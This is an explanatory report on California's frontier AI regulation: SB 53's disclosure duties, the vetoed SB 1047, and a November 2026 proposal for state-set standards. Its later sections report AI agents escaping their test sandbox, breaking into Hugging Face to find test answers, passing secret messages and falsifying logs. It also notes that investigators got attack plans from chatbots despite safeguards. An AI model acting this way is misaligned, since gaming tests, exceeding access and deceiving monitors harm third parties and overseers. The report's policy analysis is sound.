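# State-set safety and security standards for frontier AI: California's November 2026 proposal and SB 53

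## How does disclosing safety practices differ from meeting a safety standard?

State-set safety and security standards for frontier AI are minimum requirements that a state government would write and that every company building the most powerful artificial intelligence systems would have to meet. California does not have such standards yet. Its present law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of 2025, requires large developers to publish their own safety practices and follow what they publish. In November 2026 the California Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which oversees the state's Department of Technology among other bodies, recommended that the state write the minimum requirements itself. Both approaches can involve penalties and outside auditors, but the state would decide how safe is safe enough under the proposal, while SB 53 leaves that decision to each developer.

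### Frontier models and the companies that build them

The systems in question are called foundation models. A developer trains a foundation model on a very broad collection of data, and the same model can then write, program or analyze images. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model.

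"Frontier" refers to the most capable models at a given moment. Because those models keep changing, lawmakers needed a measurable threshold, and they chose computing power. SB 53, as copied in the online archive AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The count includes any later training by the developer. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would take a little over three years to reach that threshold. Developers reach it faster by running many thousands of chips at once.

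Computing power is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. It is useful because a company can usually work out in advance whether a planned model will cross the threshold, but a model below the threshold could still turn out to be dangerous. The Legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might then need a separate law.

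The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts their number at about five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Most major AI companies operate in California, and Brookings expects that they will not maintain different safety practices in different states, so a California rule could work as a national one.

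### Misuse, theft and loss of control

SB 53 is aimed at "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

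The most familiar worry is misuse, where a person gets a model's help in doing harm. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, obtained detailed plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite their safeguards, as Dille reported in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (2026). Carrying out an attack takes more than a plan, and SB 53 does not count the risk from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. Biological weapons are the more serious case, because expert help could make up for skills that an attacker lacks. California Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites "multiple instances of apparent attempts" by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products, but gives no details of them.

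Theft of a model's weights would make misuse harder to stop. A developer can refuse requests, watch for suspicious users and close accounts only while the model runs on computers it controls. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without that supervision and retrain it to stop refusing requests. An emergency order to switch the model off would not stop the stolen copy. This is why security standards are discussed alongside safety standards. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from both their own staff and outsiders.

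Loss of control, in which a model acts outside the limits its developer set without anyone asking it to, was until recently a mostly theoretical worry. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a case from the company's tests of its models' cybersecurity abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so the episode is weak evidence about how a released product behaves, but it is much better evidence about containment, because the isolation was there to make testing with reduced safeguards acceptable. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, described several incidents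 in which agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic left their testing environments and attacked outside websites and companies.

How much worse this could get is still a matter of judgment. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or higher. This result reflects the opinions of the people who answered and is not a measurement of the risk.

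Governments must decide whether to act on limited evidence about a technology that changes within months. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls this an "evidence dilemma." Acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure rules and safety standards are different responses to that problem.

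### A hygiene plan and a refrigerator

To prevent food poisoning, a city could require each restaurant to write a hygiene plan, post it in the window and follow it. Or it could require each restaurant to keep its refrigerator at or below 41°F.

Under the first rule, one careful restaurant promises in its plan to hold the refrigerator at 38°F, while another promises to store food "at a suitable temperature." An inspector finds the careful restaurant's refrigerator at 40°F and the other's at 50°F. The city can fine the careful restaurant for breaking its plan, but the other is much harder to fine because it never committed to a number. Under the second rule, the restaurant at 40°F passes and the one at 50°F fails, regardless of what their plans say.

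SB 53 is a disclosure rule. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, the document in which it explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The law lists the topics that the framework must address, but the developer chooses the content on each one, including the thresholds at which it will treat a model's abilities as dangerous. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the final bill, says that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and has developers explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

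A disclosure law like SB 53 still has force. At a hearing covered by Bloomberg Law in *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), the committee's chair, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that companies define their own safety protocols and make them public, "and then they will have to follow them." A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Before SB 53, a company could abandon a voluntary safety promise and face only criticism. Now the promise binds the company as long as it remains in the framework, though the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

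Holding developers to their own frameworks gives them a reason to keep their commitments vague, because each precise commitment creates another way to break the law. A developer whose framework commits it to four weeks of outside testing for bioweapons risk before every release would violate the law by releasing a model after only three weeks. A competitor whose framework provides for outside testing "where appropriate" could release a similar model with no outside testing and probably stay within the law. Publicity creates pressure to be more specific, since customers, journalists and researchers can read a thin framework and compare it with a rival's. The strength of that pressure depends on whether anyone reads the documents and whether the companies care.

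A fixed standard removes companies' incentive to be vague, but the government has to know enough to set one. The city can set 41°F because microbiologists know a good deal about how bacteria grow in food. No number for frontier models has that kind of scientific backing, and a test that suits this year's models may be useless for next year's. According to Ziosi and colleagues, SB 53 relies on the companies because they hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices and has them disclose evidence that later policy can use. On this view, disclosure is partly a way of finding out what a sensible standard would be. The Legislature did not present disclosure as enough by itself. It wrote in the findings that "collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care, in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

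SB 53 contains fixed requirements that apply equally to every developer it covers, which blurs the distinction between disclosing safety practices and meeting a safety standard. For example, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, the law's term for certain serious events such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days of discovering it. But this rule governs how soon the state hears about a failure, and a developer can comply fully even if its model is badly secured. The word "baseline" also blurs the distinction. In his September 2026 order, Newsom credited SB 53 with having "established baseline requirements" for deploying safe and secure AI, and two months later his office announced "baseline standards" as something new. Both descriptions are defensible if the first refers to a minimum of disclosure and the second to a minimum of safety.

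People also often treat outside auditing as a standard. An auditor can check a restaurant against its own plan or against the 41°F rule, and can likewise check an AI developer against its own plan or against a set standard. Newsom's order asked GovOps to consider a third option, in which outsiders would verify companies' safety documents under standards that an independent verification organization, a private assessor recognized by the state, had judged adequate. Neither the company nor the state would then make the final decision about what counts as safe.

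### From the 2024 veto to the November 2026 report

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on frontier models, and convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Newsom signed SB 53, which drew on their work, on September 29, 2025, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). On September 18, 2026, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Newsom issued the executive order, which gave GovOps until November 16 to recommend changes to state law. The governor's office released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18.

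GovOps proposes that the state, "not companies themselves," set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent testing, according to the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also proposes letting the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. These proposals are advice to the governor and will not bind any company unless the Legislature makes them law.

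### Who does what in the state government

The governor can direct state agencies by executive order and can sign or veto bills. The September order shows the limits of executive orders, because it sets binding deadlines for GovOps but places no duty on any AI company. On the order's best-known item, CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order only asks experts to consider a shutoff mechanism and does not require one.

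New duties for companies have to come from the Legislature. Senator Scott Wiener introduced both SB 1047 and SB 53.

GovOps, which wrote the November report, must also set up the scheme for recognizing independent verification organizations under SB 813, a 2026 law. The September order gives it until May 1, 2027 to publish the application requirements and criteria. The Department of Technology, part of GovOps, must advise the Legislature every year on whether SB 53's definitions still fit the technology, but it cannot change them itself.

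The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the incident reports. Large developers also send it confidential summaries of the risks they see in their internal use of frontier models. From January 2027, Cal OES must give the Legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53. The Attorney General also receives reports from employees who believe their company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. Under SB 53, neither the Attorney General nor Cal OES can fault a developer for a framework that requires too little, as long as the framework covers the required topics and the developer is honest about it and follows it.

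Most of this work will fall to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027. Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation based on the recommendations, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

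## What does SB 53 require, and why did it stop at disclosure?

SB 53 covers two tiers of companies and places most of its duties on the upper tier. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the text Newsom signed, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained a frontier model, or has started training one and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The upper tier is the large frontier developers, those above the $500 million revenue threshold, and only they must publish safety frameworks.

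Later training counts toward the 10^26 operations, so a developer cannot stay under the limit by training in stages. The revenue threshold includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same owner. A laboratory with a frontier model and only $40 million in sales is therefore a large frontier developer if a technology giant owns it. A company that first passes $500 million in 2026 takes on the heavier duties in 2027, because the threshold applies to the previous year's revenue.

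The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the revenue threshold, arguing that a small company can build a model as risky as a large company's. Their letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in its September 2025 analysis, gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by the expert group that Newsom convened after the 2024 veto, had also cautioned against generic thresholds based on company size and cited DeepSeek.

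The experts also advised against using computing power alone. They suggested it as an easy first filter to find companies that might deserve a closer look. Its advantage is that it can be used before a model exists, when nobody can yet test the model for dangerous abilities. SB 53 uses computing power as a first filter, but its second filter is the developer's revenue, not a closer look at the model.

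### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of SB 53's duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk," which has thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. The risk must be "foreseeable and material," the developer's work on the model must "materially contribute" to the harm, and the harm must come "from a single incident."

Each of these phrases affects how far the law reaches. "Materially contribute" means the model need not be the only cause. The law attaches no probability to "foreseeable and material," so a developer and the Attorney General could disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance qualifies. "Single incident" excludes harm that builds up slowly. In July 2025 the bill still covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct," according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A model that ran thousands of linked frauds adding up to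 $2 billion might have qualified under that wording but probably would not under the final version.

The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which takes much military use out of its scope. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

### The frontier AI framework

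A large frontier developer's framework must describe its approach to ten topics:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices
- setting the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing for them
- applying safeguards in response to the test results
- reviewing the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
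- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report
- protecting unreleased weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
- managing risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight

SB 53 sets no minimum for any of the ten topics. For instance, a developer must explain how it approaches outside standards but does not have to adopt any. A developer that plans to use very little outside assessment can apparently comply by describing that plan.

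The Legislature changed the wording in two ways during 2025. The July version required companies to describe their practices "in specific detail," while the final law requires them only to describe how they "approach" each topic, so the document may contain less. The July version also told companies to write, implement and publish the document, and the Legislature later added "comply with," which binds companies more firmly to what they write.

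Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material they removed and why.

### What companies must report

Besides the framework, which covers its general practices, a developer must publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the day it releases the model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. A developer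 can meet the requirement by including this information in a "system card," a document many companies already publish to describe a new model and its test results.

The earlier version would have required companies to disclose how much time and access outside testers got, whether the testers were independent, and what the company forbade them to say. Under the final law, someone reading a company's report may learn that outsiders took part in testing but not, for example, how much time they had with the model.

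Transparency reports cover only models that a company makes available to others. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, for example to write code or do research, and some of the worst risks could arise then. Large developers must therefore send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default is every three months, but a developer can set another reasonable schedule if it tells Cal OES in writing. The July version of the bill would have required companies to publish these assessments on their websites. By September, the bill instead required confidential summaries, which the public cannot obtain through a records request.

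The third kind of report concerns things that have already gone wrong. A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm that follows when a catastrophic risk becomes reality
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to defeat its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

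The 15-day deadline for reporting to Cal OES applies to frontier developers of any size. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES may accept compliance with equivalent federal reporting rules instead.

This definition is narrow. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft. A runaway model that destroyed $400 million worth of property without injuring anyone would probably not count as an incident either. The July version of the bill covered theft of weights whether or not anyone was hurt, as well as loss of control that damaged property, but the Legislature then limited several categories to cases of actual harm. These limits fit poorly with the 24-hour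 rule, which is meant for emergencies. Read literally, the rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, and the deceptive model is the only one of the four types that can qualify before somebody suffers harm.

The experts had recommended starting with a tightly defined set of events, because reporting systems in other fields have sometimes collected so many unimportant reports that the useful ones were hard to find. They also wanted officials to review the reports regularly and update the criteria, but SB 53 gives Cal OES no general power to widen the definition.

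### Employees, false statements and penalties

Outsiders can read a company's framework but usually cannot see whether the company follows it, so SB 53 relies heavily on insiders to report problems. A frontier developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee," someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, for reporting certain concerns. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The second ground matters in a disclosure law because a company can create serious danger without violating its own framework.

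SB 53 protects employees who report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem, but not those who report to a journalist. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence," a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

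Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The Legislature dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections in the last round of amendments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that this excludes hired auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), who may know more about a model's failures than most staff.

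The law bars all frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, when a large frontier developer fails to follow its own framework, fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned statement or fails to report an incident. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of that revenue. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so the total penalty for a company that breaks several promises at once is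 uncertain.

### Three invented firms

Suppose Firm A has $4 billion in annual revenue, Firm B has $900 million, and both have trained models using more than 10^26 operations. Both are then large frontier developers.

Firm A promises in its framework that, before every release, 20 outside biologists will spend 30 days trying to get the model to help with a biological weapon. It will not release the model if any of them succeeds. Firm B promises that two employees will spend one day on the same exercise, after which the chief executive will consider the results and decide what to do. Both companies comply with SB 53, because their frameworks cover all ten topics and they publish them on time.

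Each firm then finishes a new model. Firm A, worried about a competitor, ends its test after 20 days. None of the biologists has succeeded, and the firm releases the model. Within a morning, the two employees at Firm B get useful instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. The chief executive considers this and releases the model anyway.

The Attorney General can seek a penalty only from Firm A, which tested more thoroughly and found nothing but broke its promise of a 30-day test. Firm B kept its promises, and no provision of SB 53 forbids it from releasing its model. It has to summarize its test result in its transparency report and cannot lie about it, though it could redact details for public safety. Customers and journalists might then put heavy pressure on Firm B, and if someone used the model in an attack, victims might be able to sue under ordinary law.

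Firm A could have avoided the problem if, before cutting the test short, it had changed its framework to promise a 20-day test, and had then published the change with a justification.

Firm C has also trained a frontier model, perhaps one as capable as Firm A's, but it has $300 million in revenue and no affiliates. It escapes most of the law:

| Duty under SB 53 | Firms A and B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|
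| Publish a framework and follow it | Yes | No |
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Yes | No |
| Send Cal OES summaries of risk from internal use | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against covered employees | Yes | Yes |
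| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | Yes | No |
| Face SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million | Yes | No |

As the last row shows, Firm C must report a critical safety incident, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. If Firm C hid an incident, it would break the law without risking the $1 million penalty. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws in place, so the Attorney General might be able to act under one of those. An employee whom Firm C punished for reporting the incident could still sue. If a company with $250 million in revenue took control of Firm C, their combined revenue of $550 million would put Firm C in the upper tier.

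### What SB 1047 would have required

A year before SB 53, the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), under which Firm B's release might well have been illegal. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to some expensive modified versions of them. It had no revenue threshold, so it would have covered Firm C if the firm's model cost enough.

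Its duties began before training. A developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and build in the ability to promptly stop training and shut down every copy it controlled. It would also have had to write a safety and security protocol with requirements objective and detailed enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. The rule that requirements be this objective and detailed, which has no equivalent in SB 53, directly addressed the problem of vague promises.

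Before releasing the model or putting it to practical use, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm," such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would have had to record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and could not have released the model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained.

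SB 1047 would also have required more supervision. Starting in 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer every year, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, including the theft of weights, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models within GovOps would have approved regulations updating the computing thresholds. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

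Even so, SB 1047 contained few fixed technical requirements. Its central duty was to take "reasonable care," the flexible standard that courts apply in negligence cases. In the restaurant example, this would be closer to a rule to keep food reasonably cold, with a judge settling disputes, than to a 41°F rule. But a judge could have considered whether a developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with comparable models. Firm B's one-day test would have compared poorly with Firm A's 30 days, a comparison that has no legal effect under SB 53.

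### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to the bill's design rather than to state regulation of AI risks. He wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that "safety protocols must be adopted," and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

First, he argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether people used it in a high-risk setting or an ordinary one. Finally, he wanted rules that were based on evidence about where the technology was heading and could keep pace with it.

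SB 53 does not resolve the first two objections. It too covers only the largest models, with a revenue threshold that narrows the upper tier further, and it applies regardless of where a customer uses a model. But both objections have less force against a disclosure law. Such a law does not certify any model as safe, so it gives the public less reason for false confidence, and publishing test results burdens the developer of a harmless model much less than proving reasonable care would. Of the objections, Newsom's demand for evidence best explains why SB 53 took the form of a disclosure law, since disclosure produces some of the evidence he said was missing.

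On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that his administration had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the resulting advisory group.

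### The case for "trust but verify"

The group's June 2025 report did not endorse or oppose any bill. To address the evidence dilemma, it recommended policies that would generate evidence: public disclosure, whistleblower protection, reporting of harmful events, and independent outside testing. The experts called this "trust but verify." In their view, the state should rely on developers' knowledge of their own models, which they know best, but verify what they say because they have commercial reasons to be selective about what they tell the public.

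To support the second half, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws on two industries that concealed what they knew. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, and paid for public statements stressing how uncertain the science was. Researchers at ExxonMobil modeled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company described such projections as speculative. The experts added that they were not attributing the same motives to AI companies, many of which had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The comparison is about incentives, and it is persuasive on that limited point because a company that alone holds the evidence about its product's dangers can decide how much of it anyone else sees.

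Public information was also limited. The experts cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The average score was 47% for risks and 31% for the measures taken to reduce them. Companies already had much of the information a disclosure law would require, so the experts expected the cost of publishing it to be low.

They did not reject fixed standards in principle. One of their success stories is the building code, which they describe as "rigorous and extremely prescriptive." It limits the height of a household step to 7.5 inches, and builders can still build homes under it. But the code took a lot of trial and error to develop, and the experts described current methods for evaluating AI models as "nascent and ad hoc." In mid-2025 nobody knew what comparably specific limits to set for frontier models.

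This is a strong reason to begin with disclosure but a weaker reason to stop there, which the experts did not recommend. They wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called outside risk assessment "essential." They also warned against waiting too long. Engineers designed the early internet for a small community of trusted users. By 1988, when a student's program spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of all connected machines, the design was already hard to change.

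### How the audits came out of the bill

SB 53 set out to put these recommendations into law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its July and September 2025 analyses that the bill prescribed no particular standards, and called this a "light-touch approach." But the committee did not think companies should be the only judges of their own compliance, which it compared to a teacher letting students grade their own exams and expecting complete honesty.

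The committee therefore obtained an amendment requiring annual independent audits. Auditors would have checked whether a company was following its safety plan and whether the plan was clear enough to support "meaningful conclusions" about the company's practices. The second check would have discouraged vague plans without requiring the state to set a safety standard. Critics said there were too few qualified AI auditors, so the committee delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the profession time to grow.

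Another July amendment required developers only to disclose whether they could shut their models down, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to have that ability. The final law does not require even the disclosure.

By September the audits were gone too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed their removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns." The maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold had risen from $100 million to $500 million. The bill also no longer gave the Attorney General the power to update by regulation which developers it covered. In July the committee had written that the companies' plans would maintain "a baseline standard of safety practices." In September it changed this to "a baseline standard of transparency," which more accurately describes the law that passed.

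Anthropic supported the September version. It told the committee that SB 53 implemented "trust but verify" through disclosure and avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also argued that the bill would make permanent what leading companies were already doing, at a time when competition might tempt them to cut back. This is a real benefit, though a law that mostly formalizes existing practice requires little more of companies that already follow it. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies still found the bill too harsh. They objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, which they did not get.

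The lack of evidence is a good explanation for why SB 53 sets no pass mark for a bioweapons test, since no one could have defended a particular number in 2025, but it does not explain why the audits were removed. An auditor would not have needed a state standard to check whether Firm A ran its test for 30 days, and delaying the audits until 2030 had already addressed the complaint that there were too few auditors. Removing them was a concession to the bill's opponents, and it left SB 53 relying much more on trust in developers than on verification.

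## What did SB 53's first year show?

In SB 53's first year, Anthropic and OpenAI published safety commitments that the state could enforce. It is harder to establish whether they kept them. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, state officials concluded that the law did not require a report. The record is still limited because the law has been in force for only eleven months and Cal OES's first annual summary of incidents is not due to the Legislature until January 2027. Most of what the public knows comes from the companies, journalists and the Attorney General.

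### The frameworks and the missing risk tiers

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before the law took effect, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. As the AI news site TensorFeed pointed out, each company also kept an older, voluntary policy (Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework). The companies can rewrite their voluntary policies whenever they like, but SB 53 requires them to follow their compliance documents.

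Having two documents lets a company put its more ambitious promises in the one that the state cannot enforce. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades nine AI companies twice a year. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped one such promise, which was to pause development if their models approached certain danger points. Anthropic had argued in 2025 that SB 53 would make permanent what leading companies were already doing, but the law did not make their promises to pause permanent.

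The law also required little that was new. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills through June 2026, found that the more demanding proposals had failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law.

OpenAI's compliance framework is nonetheless fairly specific. It commits the company to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI assigns the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier requires particular precautions. OpenAI defined the tiers itself, so its "tier two" may not match any category at Anthropic, and readers who want to know which company is stricter have to compare two different scales.

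In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of the four risks, and had instead published evaluations under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements."

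OpenAI has a reasonable defense for cyberattacks, since it rated the models and published the ratings, though on a different scale. Its defense is much weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk at all. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately. But SB 53 separately requires a large developer to summarize its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a model, so private tiers would not obviously put OpenAI in compliance.

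This episode is the best evidence so far that publication can work as its supporters hoped. A small nonprofit compared OpenAI's promises with what the company had published, found a mismatch and got national press coverage for it. The nonprofit could do this only because OpenAI had promised something definite.

The case also shows how little an outsider can check or do. The Midas Project could see that a rating was missing from a public document, but not whether OpenAI ran its tests properly. It also cannot sue for SB 53's penalties, which would total at most $3 million for three violations. Mission Local reported that Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had tried to add annual audits to the bill, told a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

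### The attack on Hugging Face

The hearing was about OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. They had escaped while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack with reduced safeguards, and they apparently targeted Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were among those involved.

The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Department of Justice later filed against OpenAI. Hugging Face described more than 17,000 automated actions carried out within hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found where the messages were, and 700 joined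 the attack.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help, then announced it on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI disclosed a separate case in which an unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. On July 21, it said that its models were behind the Hugging Face attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

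Much of the fuller account comes from a report that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published in late August. OpenAI voluntarily gave them access but limited what they could examine. They looked at 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive the security failures were, or how effectively the company had responded. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not of what OpenAI knew and when.

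Over the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers, and Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website. Matias and Zhang (2026) noted in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that some of the incidents at other firms were not discovered, let alone disclosed, until developers looked for them after the Hugging Face attack.

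### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, told the August 10 hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable."

Three of the four types of critical safety incident require an injury, a death or an actual catastrophe. OpenAI clearly did lose control of its models, but nobody has suggested that the attack caused any of these, so it is easy to accept that the attack doesn't fit those three types.

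The remaining type, in which a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. Agents that falsify their own logs seem to fit that description well.

SB 53's reporting exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. A company does not have to report that a model falsified logs if the test was designed to see whether it would. If the model falsifies logs during a different test, the exclusion arguably does not apply.

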